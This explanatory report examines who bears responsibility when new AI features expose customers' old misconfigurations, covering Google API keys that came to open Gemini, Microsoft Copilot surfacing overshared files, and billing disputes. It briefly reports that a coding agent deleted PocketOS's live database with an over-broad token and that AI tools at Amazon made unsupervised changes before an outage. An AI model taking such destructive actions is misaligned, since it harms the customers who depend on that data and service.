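# Vendor responsibility when new AI features expose customers' existing misconfigurations

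## How can a new AI feature turn an old setting into a breach?

Companies that sell business software now add AI features to products that their customers configured years earlier. These features can give an old setting new consequences. For example, a forgotten file may appear in a chat answer, or a key that was harmless on a web page may begin to give access to private data and run up charges. The software company tends to say that the setting was the customer's responsibility, while the customer tends to say that the feature changed what the setting meant. Contracts, negligence law, product liability, data protection law and newer rules on secure design each settle part of this dispute.

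In an invented example, a payroll clerk in 2021 wants three managers to check a spreadsheet of salaries. The clerk chooses the sharing option "everyone in the organisation" because it is quicker than typing three names. The managers read the sheet and everybody forgets about it. Five years later, the firm's software supplier adds an AI assistant that answers questions in ordinary language by searching the files its user may open. An employee asks it what a fair raise would be. The answer includes a colleague's salary and, from a column of notes, the colleague's long sick leave. This happens without a break-in or any change to the sharing setting since 2021.

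The supplier is the vendor, which runs or sells the platform and adds the AI feature. The firm is the customer, the organisation or developer that uses the platform and controls its own settings. The colleague is the affected person, someone who has no contract with the vendor but whose data is compromised or money is lost. The colleague did not choose the software and could not have corrected the setting.

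### Permissions, keys and defaults

A permission is a rule that lets a particular account read, change or delete particular things. Programs need permissions too. A program commonly identifies itself to an online service with an API key, a string of characters that it sends with each request. Some keys (or "tokens", which are closely related) give access to much more than others, and engineers call the extent of that access the token's scope. Railway, a company that hosts other firms' applications, offers several kinds of token. According to its *Public API* documentation, an account token allows anything its owner may do across all of the owner's resources, while a workspace token gives access to only one workspace.

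A default is the setting that applies when the user doesn't choose one, so someone who never opens the settings page is using settings the vendor picked.

A misconfiguration is a setting that gives more access than its owner intends or needs. The payroll sheet is an example of oversharing, where files or sites are open to more people inside an organisation than need them. A misconfiguration is latent while it has caused no harm, either because nobody has found it or because it opens nothing of value. Many customers do not check for misconfigurations. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a study by Syskit, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, in which only 43% of organisations with AI agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review. Syskit has a commercial interest in that number, and a missing review does not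 mean that data has leaked, but it does mean that many firms switch these tools on without knowing what the tools can reach.

### Three routes to exposure

An AI feature can turn a latent misconfiguration into a harmful one in three ways:

- Exposure by search: the feature finds material that a user was already permitted to open. The payroll sheet is a case of it, and so are the overshared files that Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant, brings up for employees.
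- Exposure by changed permission: the feature makes an existing setting or credential open something it did not open before. A shop publishes a Google key in its web page to display a map, and years later the same key opens the shop's files in Gemini, Google's AI service.
- Exposure by action: an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, uses permissions that are too broad to do something the customer did not want. A developer asks a coding agent to repair a test system, and the agent deletes the live database.

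These cases differ in what the same setting allowed before the feature arrived. The employee could already have opened the payroll sheet, with enough searching. A thief could not have used the shop's key to open any private files. The developer's credentials could already have deleted the database, but the people who held them had no wish to delete it.

### Mistake, changed rule or broken software

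Fault depends on how the access became too wide, so knowing the route is not enough to assign it. Arguments about these incidents often group together situations that have little in common.

In the payroll case, the customer made a mistake, because the clerk did not choose the narrower option the menu offered. Vendors have cases like this in mind when they cite the shared responsibility model, the published division of security tasks that usually makes customers responsible for their own settings.

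The shop with the map followed the vendor's instructions, and the vendor later changed what the key could do. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon objects to calling this a "misconfiguration". He calls it privilege escalation, meaning that a credential gained powers its owner never meant to give it, because the key was harmless when the developer published it and no warning came when that changed. His objection is fair if "misconfiguration" implies blame. But the word can also simply mean that the key gives more access than its owner intends, which is true once the vendor expands that access, whoever is at fault.

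Sometimes the customer's setting is right and the vendor's software ignores it. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a case from February 2026, when Microsoft acknowledged that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential, despite policies meant to block it. Managing permissions more carefully would not have helped those customers, so this was not a case of customer misconfiguration.

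In April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test environment for PocketOS, which serves car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the agent used a broadly scoped token to delete a storage volume at Railway, and PocketOS lost its live database and the backups on that volume. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, pointed out that the token had account-wide access, the maximum possible, although the right scope existed. By that account, the customer made the mistake. PocketOS complained, however, that it had created the token for routine work on web domains without knowing it could delete live data, and that Railway's interface carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. Railway has since changed the interface so that such deletions can be undone. The change doesn't prove that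 Railway was at fault, but it does show that a simple safeguard was available.

Responsibility in the PocketOS case is also harder to assign because two vendors were involved. Railway ran the platform, whose permissions were too easy to misuse, and Cursor supplied the AI agent that misused them. The dispute is simpler when a vendor adds an agent to its own platform, because one company fills both roles.

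In one disputed case, Amazon was both the vendor and the customer. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarised reporting by the *Financial Times*, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let AI coding tools make changes without oversight, and a 13-hour outage followed. Amazon disputed the account. It blamed "misconfigured access controls", not AI, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also said that the interruption, in December 2025, affected a single cost-reporting service in one region. The two explanations are compatible, since the outage required both an over-broad role that permitted the deletion and a tool that carried it out. Asking whether the setting or the AI was responsible is therefore often a mistake. The Decoder also notes that Amazon made peer review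 mandatory only after the incidents, which suggests that Amazon saw some need to supervise the tools, though peer review would have caught a careless engineer's mistake just as well.

### Why an open file can be safe for years

The payroll sheet did no harm for five years because finding it took effort. An employee would have had to suspect that it existed and then open one folder after another. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that permission systems assume enough friction will deter people who are merely curious, but that agents "don't get frustrated or tired."

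American law has called this kind of protection "practical obscurity" since 1989. The term comes from a dispute over the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal government records, with exceptions, some of them for personal privacy. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Out of sight, out of bounds* (2009), the dispute began in 1978, when the committee and a CBS reporter asked the FBI for the rap sheets (criminal histories) of four brothers with alleged ties to organised crime. Most of the information in a rap sheet was already public, and anyone could have assembled it by visiting courthouses and sheriffs' offices county by county, but the FBI had put it all in one computer file. The FBI released the sheets of three brothers after their deaths and withheld the sheet of the fourth, who was alive.

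The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the FBI's claim to the privacy exemption, in part because the public could already access the individual entries in local systems. The Supreme Court disagreed in *US Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, holding that a person keeps a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of scattered facts, and that a compilation threatens that interest even if each fact is public somewhere. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), a guidance note for federal agencies, quotes the Court's remark that if the items were "freely available", nobody would need the Freedom of Information Act to obtain them.

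The appeals court's reasoning is very close to the defence vendors now offer for AI search, which is that the user could already see the information. The Supreme Court did not think that reasoning was enough. Its decision should not carry too much weight, though, because the Court was interpreting an exemption in a statute about government records. It ruled on what an agency may withhold and placed no duty on anyone who builds a search tool.

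The idea also has critics, including the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the case. The Committee complains that courts have since used obscurity to withhold information that was once public, and describes a man who could not get back documents that the government had released to him years before. The idea is hard to apply because obscurity comes in degrees, and the Court did not say how much effort makes a fact obscure.

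Hartzog and Stutzman (2013) define information as obscure online if it lacks one or more of four factors that people need to find or understand it: search visibility, unprotected access, identification and clarity. Staff had unprotected access to the payroll sheet, but it had hardly any search visibility. An AI assistant adds search visibility, and may add clarity too by turning abbreviations and column codes into a sentence. Permission settings control only one of the four factors, so an assistant can remove most of the file's practical protection without changing any permissions.

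Facebook users met the same problem well before chat assistants, when the company announced Graph Search in January 2013. The tool let people search what others on the site had posted, liked and joined. It changed no privacy settings, and Facebook said so repeatedly. In a statement to WNYC Studios, it told users, "You can only see what you could already view elsewhere on Facebook." The tool still caused alarm. Tom Scott, who ran a blog of real Graph Search queries, told WNYC that many people join groups because of events in their past. The messages in such a group may be private while membership is not, and Scott thought a malicious person could use some searches to cause "immediate and quite distressing harm". The Nation's *Why Graph Search Could Be Facebook’s Largest Privacy Invasion Ever* argued that many people who would share several facts separately would balk at releasing them together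 as a dossier.

In *Obscurity*, Hartzog and Selinger (2013) accepted that Facebook was respecting its users' settings but argued that this didn't solve the problem. They wrote that information that is hard to find or understand is to some degree safe, and that better search removes that safety. They doubted that stalkers would cause most of the harm and expected much of it to come by accident from well-meant searches, which is how the employee in the payroll case came to read about a colleague's sick leave. They also asked how users could anticipate every query that might expose them. A firm with a decade of shared folders could have the same difficulty anticipating which queries might expose its files.

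Obscurity was never a control that anyone chose, and it didn't stop a determined insider, who could have read the payroll sheet at any time. A customer who relied on it was relying on other people's lack of interest. This is why the vendor's position looks strongest when the exposure comes through search. The argument doesn't apply to the shop's map key, which anybody could read in the source of the web page. The key was safe because it gave access to nothing valuable, and it became unsafe when that changed.

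### What people lose

The losses differ in kind, and each branch of law covers only some of them.

The most familiar result is disclosed data. This may be the customer's own secret, such as a plan for layoffs, or personal data about someone else. Data protection law covers only personal data.

Unauthorised charges arise when a stranger uses the customer's key to buy computing. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) cites a developer who faced $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a key's theft. The customer owes this money to the vendor, which can cancel the bill. A developer in that position may have no personal data at stake, so data protection law may be of little use.

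Interrupted service includes the outage at Amazon and, at its worst, the destruction of data, as happened at PocketOS. A stolen key can also interrupt service without any deletion. Leon notes that an attacker can use up the customer's quota and shut down its legitimate AI services.

Harm to affected persons often follows from one of the other losses. A deletion at a hosting company disrupted the work of car-rental businesses that depended on PocketOS, though they may never have dealt with the hosting company themselves. The colleague in the payroll case has lost privacy and perhaps some standing at work, and has no contract with the vendor to sue under.

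## What happened when old Google API keys began to open Gemini?

In February 2026 Leon, a researcher at Truffle Security, which makes a scanner for leaked credentials, reported finding 2,863 working Google API keys on public web pages. Their owners had published them for other services, such as maps, but the keys also gave access to Gemini. Over the following months, customers reported being billed for AI services they said they had never used.

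### How a map key became a Gemini key

Developers who want to use a Google service in their own software set up a project in Google Cloud. The project holds their API keys, a list of the services they have switched on, and their billing account. For years, Google used an ordinary key mainly to identify which project to bill.

A key used for that purpose could be public. A Google map on a web page loads in the visitor's browser, so the key sits in the page's code. Google told developers in its Maps documentation to put it there. Google also wrote in the security checklist for Firebase, its toolkit for building apps, that keys were "not secret" and that developers "can safely embed them in client code", which runs on the user's device.

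Google's Maps documentation did include a warning, quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land (2026): "Remember to restrict the API key before using it in production." An application restriction limits where requests may come from, such as a single website, while an API restriction limits which services the key opens. Only an API restriction would have reliably kept a map key out of Gemini, because, as Leon notes, an attacker can get around the website check. A key with neither restriction was "Unrestricted", the default, and worked for every service in the project, including any switched on later.

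Gemini was one of those later services. In *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026), Leon said that Google had begun accepting the public keys for its AI models about three years earlier. Once anyone on a team enabled the Gemini API in a project, perhaps for an internal experiment, the project's unrestricted keys also worked for Gemini. Google did not display a warning, ask for confirmation or send an email. The person who enabled Gemini might never have heard of the map key, which a colleague or an outside web designer could have published years before.

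A stranger who copied the key could then use Gemini at the project's expense and read files that its owner had uploaded there. The stranger's requests went straight to Google rather than through the customer's website, so limits and alarms on the website could not block or detect them.

### What Truffle Security found

Leon's team found the 2,863 keys by searching the November 2025 Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been in the source of a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, and nothing on that page used AI. When the team tried the key, Gemini accepted it and returned a list of available models. Leon argues that if Google's own engineers could not avoid the problem, it is unrealistic to expect every other developer to do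 so.

The 2,863 figure counts keys that Gemini accepted, but it doesn't show how many of the projects held private files or how many of the keys thieves had used. The count is also partial because Common Crawl covers only some of the web and leaves out phone apps. PPC Land reports that Quokka, a mobile security firm, scanned 250,000 apps and found more than 35,000 different Google keys, but those keys don't necessarily open Gemini.

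A smaller study by the security firm CloudSEK gives more evidence about private data. According to TechRadar's *'$15K bill destroyed a solo developer's startup'*, CloudSEK found 32 exposed keys in 22 Android apps with more than 500 million combined installations. In one app, ELSA Speak, which people use to practise English, the researchers accessed audio files that users had submitted. Those users were affected even though they had no say over the app's keys and would probably never have learned that it used a Google project.

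### From "intended" to "privilege escalation"

Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025 through Google's channel for outside researchers. Four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. The researchers objected, and on 1 December they sent examples from Google's own websites. The next day Google changed the report's category from "Customer Issue" to "Bug", raised its severity and asked for the full list of keys.

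On 12 December Google shared a plan and began to block the exposed keys from Gemini. On 13 January 2026 it settled on the label "Single-Service Privilege Escalation, READ". The underlying flaw was still not fixed when the researchers' 90-day disclosure window closed on 19 February, and Leon published about a week later.

Leon argues that this was not a misconfiguration. The obvious objection is that the developer had left the key unrestricted, against Google's advice. Lúcio answers this in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum about the website of his family's tyre shop in Brazil. He argues that nobody in 2021 could have restricted a key against a service that did not yet exist.

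That answer is weaker than it sounds, because an API restriction lists the services a key may open. A key limited to Maps in 2021 would still not have worked for Gemini in 2025. Lúcio's better argument is that the precaution seemed to matter little at the time, since an unrestricted map key exposed its owner mainly to unwanted map requests. Google made the risk much larger after customers had already skipped the precaution.

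Google's final label supports Leon's technical point that the keys gained a new power. But the label is a rating in a bug-handling system, and Google did not accept liability by applying it.

### Whose keys ran up the bills?

The $82,000 bill that Truffle Security cites went to a team of three developers in Mexico. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that the bill was $82,314.44, that the misuse began on 11 or 12 February 2026, and that the team usually paid about $180 a month. A Google representative cited the shared responsibility model. The developers said even a third of the sum could bankrupt them.

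The published reports don't establish that this case is an example of the old-key problem, though people often cite it as one. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes a suspected theft and attributes the idea of an old public key to other users on Reddit. Maruccia notes conflicting claims about whether the developers had uploaded the key to a public code repository such as GitHub, and the developers denied knowingly exposing it. The usual $180 in spending was also on Gemini, so the team may have lost a key it had always meant for Gemini, which would make this an ordinary leak.

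Rod Danan's case fits the pattern better. Danan runs Prentus, which helps people prepare for job interviews. He told Johnson that he had put a Maps key in the public part of his site on Google's guidance. His monthly bill had never exceeded $50. In March 2026 he received an alert about a $3,000 charge, and he was charged another $5,000 while he looked for the cause. By the time he shut the service down, he had paid $10,138, nearly all of it for AI video and images.

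Three other customers have described charges on old keys. These are their own accounts, and all three were trying to get the charges cancelled.

- Lúcio created a Maps key in 2021 and enabled Gemini in December 2025, through Google's AI Studio, to build a small tool for classifying tyres. On 10 June 2026 somebody used the old key to make almost 600,000 requests. He put the cost at about $14,000, against a usual monthly bill of $44.
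- An unnamed customer, in *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, blames a Maps key from November 2018 for charges of $19,522.33. The project never went into production, and the customer doesn't explain how the attackers found the key.
- A Korean startup described a key that Firebase had created in 2016. As the Ukrainian news site dev.ua reported, attackers began to use it on 18 April 2026 and ran up $67,000 in 19 hours. Google at first refused to cancel the bill.

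Lúcio's evidence is the most detailed. He took figures from Google's monitoring tools, which attributed 593,546 of roughly 594,000 requests to the 2021 key. He also found single test requests on the two days before the attack, which suggests somebody was checking which keys worked. He published his methods and offered the underlying records on request, so Google could easily check the claim.

Google gave Johnson a different general explanation, calling the charges an industry-wide problem and saying that the vast majority of incidents began with compromised credentials, such as keys that customers had accidentally put in public code repositories. Theft of AI access certainly extends beyond old Google API keys. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes attacks that cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars, and eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to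 $1 Million* (2026) cites a Google figure of more than $100,000 a day in fraudulent charges. Some of the forum complaints also involve keys that were created for Gemini. The founder of an Indian education startup, replying to Lúcio, said that a key from AI Studio had cost his firm about $80,000.

But Google's explanation does not fit a customer like Danan, who says he made his key public because Google told him to. Only Google has the records to determine how many of the bills came from old public keys and how many from ordinary leaks.

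### Refunds

Google first refused Danan a refund, telling him it had found no evidence of fraud. After Johnson's article appeared in May 2026, Google reimbursed Danan and Isuru Fonseka, the other customer who had spoken on the record. Another customer wrote in *$6,982.53 unauthorized Gemini API charges, 12 days into Billing/Finance review* that attention from Google staff on the public forum had been "the unlock" in comparable cases.

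Customers who stayed with the normal process describe slow and uneven results. Google approved a full adjustment for the 2018 key on 24 August but had not processed it by 10 September. Meanwhile, the customer's Google reseller had asked for payment in instalments. The Indian startup said Google had cancelled 75% of its bill, leaving it owing about $20,000. Lúcio wrote that he had dealt with three support agents in five days and that each had started from the beginning. These accounts may not be typical, since customers whom Google refunded promptly would have had little reason to post.

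Some customers asked their banks to reverse the charges, which can disrupt their payments for other Google services. PPC Land describes a developer who disputed charges after an unrelated Gemini billing error in 2025. Google responded by disabling the developer's payment profile, which also cut off payments for YouTube Premium and the Play Store.

No lawsuit or regulatory action over the key charges appears to have become public by early December 2026. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* covers a different case, which alleged that Google used Gemini to track private communications. The judge dismissed that case with permission to amend. Refunds may be one reason for the lack of lawsuits over the key charges, since customers who get their money back have little left to sue for.

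### Spending limits

A low budget did not protect these customers, because a Google Cloud budget triggers an alert but does not stop spending. Tom's Hardware reported that a customer named Davies received a bill of about $18,000 for usage through a forgotten public key, despite having a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap.

On 16 March 2026 Google introduced spend caps in AI Studio, which let customers set a monthly dollar limit for a project. The limit stays in place until the customer changes it. But the cap takes about ten minutes to work, and Google holds customers responsible for any spending in that time. At the pace Danan described, $5,000 in five minutes, ten minutes would cost about $10,000, roughly what he lost without a working cap.

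Google also sets its own limit for each billing account, which rises automatically as the account moves to a higher tier. One customer told Johnson he had expected a limit of $250 to hold. Google explained that the limit can reach $100,000 once the account is more than a month old and has spent $1,000 over its lifetime. If stolen usage counts towards that $1,000, a thief can raise the limit by spending.

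Google kept the automatic increases even after refunding Danan and Fonseka. When it announced them in March, it said they would let developers with a good payment record reach higher quotas with "less friction". Some customers want that. Donald, in *Why "[Billing Update] Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps starting Apr 2026"*, complained that caps could interrupt his service and asked why Google could not "just charge us and let us pay". A firm whose app suddenly becomes popular would lose business if Google cut it off, but the same rule also covers a tyre shop that pays $44 a month and has no such worry.

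Reacting quickly did not help much either. TechRadar describes a solo developer who revoked a key within minutes of a billing alert, but the charges had already reached $15,400 because Google's billing reports lag behind actual use. Lúcio put the lag in his own case at ten hours in one post and about 32 hours in another. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), researchers at the security firm Aikido also found in ten trials that a deleted Google key could keep working for up to 23 minutes.

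### The redesign

Google narrowed the old keys' access in stages. On 7 May 2026 it began blocking long-dormant unrestricted keys. It also started requiring at least one API restriction on each new key made in its Cloud Console, Truffle Security reported. On 19 June Gemini stopped accepting any unrestricted keys, and Google cited "unauthorized usage and billing risks". Truffle Security considers the core problem solved, because a key made for Maps can no longer become a Gemini key just because someone enables Gemini in the same project.

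Even after the June change, customers could go wrong by following Google's short notice, which offered the option of restricting an existing key to the Gemini API. If the key was on a public web page, this would stop the map from working and still let strangers use the key for Gemini. Google's longer documentation has separate instructions for keys that are also used for other services, but a customer in a hurry might read only the notice.

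Google's last planned step was to end Gemini's support for the older "standard" keys in September 2026. Early that month, its documentation still listed this step as upcoming, and it is unclear whether Google kept to the date. The replacement "auth keys" work only with Gemini by default. Each belongs to a service account, an identity that Google can give narrow permissions.

Work on a related weakness continued into the autumn. Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026) reports that Firebase would start rejecting Gemini requests from apps that could not prove they were genuine. Developers could postpone the change until 21 January 2027, because it would also break older versions of apps still on people's phones.

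### What each side could have known, and when

Neither Google nor these customers could have planned for Gemini when the keys were created, between 2016 and 2021. But customers could have limited their keys to Maps in a few minutes, and Google could have required that limit from the start, as it later did in 2026.

In 2023, Google alone decided which keys its new AI services would accept, and it chose to accept a type that it had been telling developers for years to publish. Customers saw no sign of the change because their keys looked and worked the same as before. According to the Korean startup, Google introduced automatic restrictions on Firebase keys in May 2024 but never applied them to the startup's key. If so, Google had seen a reason to restrict old keys well before Truffle Security wrote to it.

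In August 2025, a Google billing error charged customers for images they never generated, and one developer reported a bill of more than $70,000. The cause was Google's own pricing mistake, not stolen keys, but the error showed how fast charges could grow without a hard spending limit. OpenAI and Anthropic already offered such limits, according to PPC Land.

Both Google and the customer could have acted when the customer enabled Gemini, as Lúcio did on 27 December 2025. He could have opened the page that lists his keys, where Google marks unrestricted ones with a warning icon, though he had no particular reason to look. Google had classified the problem as a bug 25 days earlier. AI Studio limited the new keys it made for him to Gemini but left his 2021 key unrestricted. A warning on the screen where he approved Gemini would have reached him when he needed it, with very little effort from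 Google.

Between 2 December and Leon's publication in late February, Google knew about the flaw, but most customers had no way to know about it. Companies commonly keep a flaw quiet while they fix it, because thieves would also learn from the publicity. That is a good reason not to publish, but a weaker reason not to write privately to the owners of unrestricted keys. In February, Leon still listed as an open question whether Google would tell them.

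After publication, customers who followed security news could check for old keys and restrict them, and from 16 March they could also set a cap. But those who relied on Google's documentation would not have learned of the risk. PPC Land found that Google updated the Firebase checklist on 26 February without adding a caution about Gemini, and that the Maps documentation of 27 February did not mention the risk.

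By the time of the attack on Lúcio's key, Google had known about the flaw for more than six months, and the general block was nine days away. He says Google's warning email reached him only after the attack. Google had some reason to wait, because an immediate block would have broken apps whose developers used unrestricted keys for Gemini on purpose. But this reason hardly applies to a key with five years of map traffic and almost no history of Gemini use. Google could probably have blocked such a key from Gemini without the owner noticing. The May block on dormant keys was a similar measure, but it missed Lúcio's key, perhaps because the shop's map still used it every day.

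## Do workplace AI assistants create oversharing or reveal it?

Google's old Maps API keys gained a new capability when Gemini arrived, whereas Microsoft 365 Copilot does not change permissions. Microsoft therefore presents Copilot as revealing oversharing that already existed. This is accurate in that users could already open the overshared files, but Copilot makes it much more likely that somebody will find them.

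### How Copilot answers a question

Copilot is a paid add-on to Microsoft 365, the suite that includes Word, Outlook, Teams and SharePoint, which firms use to store shared files on internal sites. In July 2026 Microsoft reported over 30 million paid Copilot licences. *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026) puts this at about 6.75% of the suite's installed base.

Before anyone asks a question, Copilot builds an index of the text in a firm's SharePoint files, according to Microsoft's documentation. Like an ordinary index, it records which words appear in which file. It also stores content as vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that items with similar meanings lie close together.

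Copilot searches for content that is close in meaning to a user's question, as well as content that shares its words. In Microsoft's example, a user wants an email in which a colleague praised a supplier's design work, and the search also covers words such as "elated" and "excited". Similarly, a question about a fair raise could lead to a spreadsheet called "comp review", even though they share no words.

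Copilot then applies the user's permissions. It can draw only on content the user may open, and only from sites the firm has left searchable. According to Microsoft's training material, Copilot next adds the text it has found to the user's question, sends both to a large language model, which writes an answer, and checks that answer for security, compliance and privacy problems before showing it to the user.

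The permission check depends on how somebody shared the file, and the differences are easy to miss. A link that works for everyone in the organisation makes the file available to Copilot only for employees who have opened the link, and does not add the file to the organisation-wide index. If the payroll clerk in the earlier example had only sent such a link to three managers, Copilot should not show the sheet to a colleague who never clicked on it. It could show the sheet if the clerk had given access to the group "Everyone except external users", or had saved it on a site set to "public", which Microsoft explains means that anyone in the organisation can find the site's contents. A clerk choosing between these options in 2021 had little reason to care about the difference.

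### The same access, 200 times the readers

An invented example shows how much discovery can change while permissions stay fixed. A salary file is open to 5,000 staff. Each of them has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it in a given year by browsing through folders. The expected number of viewers is the number of people with access multiplied by the chance that each one finds the file:

5,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.05 viewers a year, or one every 20 years.

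The firm then switches on an assistant, and the chance that each employee finds the file by asking a question is 1 in 500:

5,000 × 1/500 = 10 viewers a year.

That is 200 times as many, with the same 5,000 people allowed to open the file. If staff find the file independently of one another, then before the assistant was introduced the firm had about a 78% chance of going five years without a viewer. It could easily have taken those years as a sign that its settings were fine. With the assistant, its chance of going even one year without a viewer is about 1 in 22,000.

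The customer decided how many people had access, and the vendor's feature made each of them more likely to find the file, so either party can point to something the other did. The customer can still reduce the risk alone. If it cuts access to 25 people, the expected number of viewers falls back to 0.05 a year, even with the assistant running. If it limits access to the three managers who needed the file, the expected number falls to 0.006 a year, and any viewer would be someone who is supposed to see it.

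How much an assistant increases exposure will vary from file to file. Staff could already find a salary sheet on a busy human resources site fairly easily, so an assistant would change little there.

Better discovery is also a large part of what customers pay for. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial with 20,000 UK government staff in late 2024. Over 70% of users agreed that Copilot cut the time they spent searching for information and on mundane tasks. A search tool that helps staff find a useful file will also help them find a salary file, unless it can distinguish between them. Microsoft can't plausibly claim to be surprised by this, since its own guidance anticipates it.

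### Microsoft's position

Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* calls oversharing "the single largest data security risk" for organisations deploying Copilot. The guide says that Copilot does not give anyone more access but makes existing access "far more visible and efficient". Its example resembles the payroll sheet. A SharePoint site containing sensitive HR documents is shared with "Everyone except external users". The guide also warns that an intruder who takes over an employee's account can use AI to search everything that account can open.

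Microsoft's other pages use milder language. Its deployment blueprint calls oversharing "one of the most common risks". A 2024 version of its SharePoint advice warned that users "might see" Copilot as exposing overshared content, which makes the exposure sound like a matter of perception. The stronger statement is more useful to customers. Microsoft can also cite it as evidence that it warned them, though the same statement shows that Microsoft expected this kind of harm.

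Minasyan (2025), writing for Microsoft in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, says that most internal oversharing comes from configuration issues, not malice. He lists sites open to the whole organisation, sharing options that default to "everyone", and folders whose permissions no longer match those of the site around them. Some independent commentators go further in Microsoft's favour. Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* argues that Copilot is working as designed and has exposed years of poor data management. It adds that IT departments knew about the problem before they rolled Copilot out, but put off fixing it because the work was expensive.

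This argument is persuasive when an administrator knew that a site was too open and left it that way, but less so when the excess access came from a default. Microsoft now advises customers preparing for Copilot to change their default sharing links from organisation-wide to specific people, which implies that many customers still have the wider default. An employee who accepted that default did not really decide to give 5,000 people access, and an administrator who never visited the settings page may not have decided to either.

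### What the safeguards cost and who switches them on

Microsoft offers many controls. Some come with Copilot, while others depend on the customer's Microsoft 365 plan, which can be E3 or the more expensive E5.

| Safeguard | What it does | Who switches it on | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | Keeps out files that the user may not open | Nobody; always on | Part of Copilot |
| SharePoint Advanced Management | Reports on overshared, inactive and ownerless sites | Administrator | Included with Copilot |
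| Restricted Content Discovery | Hides a site's files from Copilot and company-wide search, except from users who recently worked with them | Administrator, site by site | Included, as part of Advanced Management |
| Restricted Access Control | Limits a site to a chosen group, whatever the older sharing settings allow | Administrator, site by site | Included, as part of Advanced Management |
| Default data risk assessment | Checks the 100 most active sites each week for overshared sensitive files | Runs by default | Microsoft groups the tool with E5 |
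| Data loss prevention policy | Stops Copilot from using files with chosen sensitivity labels | Administrator | Microsoft lists it under E5 |

In its 2024 advice, Microsoft said that some of the features it recommended needed a separate Advanced Management licence. By September 2025, as Minasyan notes, Copilot licences included it, but the tools still differ between plans. Microsoft's *Episode 1*, guidance for E3 customers, relies on manual controls and basic automation, while *Episode 2* describes tools that automate protection at scale for E5 customers. An E3 customer with the same shared folders as an E5 customer must therefore do more of the cleanup by hand.

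The permission check is the only safeguard that protects a customer who does nothing, and it can't detect that a permission is too broad. The weekly assessment needs little effort but covers the busiest sites. A forgotten payroll sheet is more likely to be on a site that hardly anyone visits, which is scanned only if an administrator sets up a custom assessment.

Several of the other controls depend on labels. In May 2026 tests reported in Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools*, a data loss prevention policy stopped Copilot from using a labelled file, but Copilot could read an unlabelled file containing sensitive information. Customers can set up rules to label such files automatically, but this adds to what they have to configure. Microsoft's presentation *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Ke and Minasyan, 2026) lists "secure defaults" for the first day of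 a deployment, including writing data loss prevention policies and requiring labels on new sites. These are not defaults in the ordinary sense, because they have no effect until the customer sets them up.

The same tests covered three rival assistants, ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise, which customers can connect to their SharePoint files. Microsoft found that all three read a labelled file that a policy blocked Copilot from reading. The comparison is marketing, and a policy written for Copilot was unlikely to restrict other companies' products. The testers gave each assistant a link to the file and asked for a summary, so they did not measure how readily the assistants would find the file in response to a vaguer question. Still, the rules a customer has carefully configured for Copilot may not apply when it connects a second assistant.

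Customers get more notice than Google gave the owners of old map keys. A firm has to buy Copilot licences, so it knows it is adding the product, and Microsoft's warnings about oversharing are public. In its blueprint, Microsoft suggests a pilot with up to 100 popular, low-risk sites. But the pilot is optional, and administrators see the warnings only if they read the guidance. The indexing needs no action from the customer, and Microsoft says administrators cannot disable it. They can exclude individual sites, but this also removes those sites from ordinary search, and Microsoft suggests it only for sensitive data such as payroll.

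Early Copilot customers had less help. Redmond, who writes guides for Microsoft 365 administrators, recalls that when Microsoft announced Copilot in March 2023, customers had unmanaged permissions and relied on obscurity instead of planned protection. He calls the lack of guardrails at the time "staggering" and says the available tools are very different now.

The affected person gets no notice under any of these arrangements. Employees can stop Copilot from using work data to answer their own questions, but they have no similar setting to keep their salaries in the spreadsheet out of the answers other people get.

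### How common is oversharing?

Government trials provide the best independent evidence, because the agencies running them had no permission-management software to sell. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) ran a Copilot trial across the public service in 2024. The DTA's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI* reports that some participants gained access to documents they should not have had permission to open. Copilot brought up sensitive data that staff had not classified or stored properly, largely because their agencies had not checked for such problems before the trial.

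An official from one agency told the DTA that staff had found information they shouldn't have had because SharePoint was poorly managed, but that this was "not a Copilot issue". The official was in effect accepting blame for the agency, so the remark is good evidence that customers can see the problem as Microsoft does. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the poor management predated Copilot and staff came across the files through Copilot.

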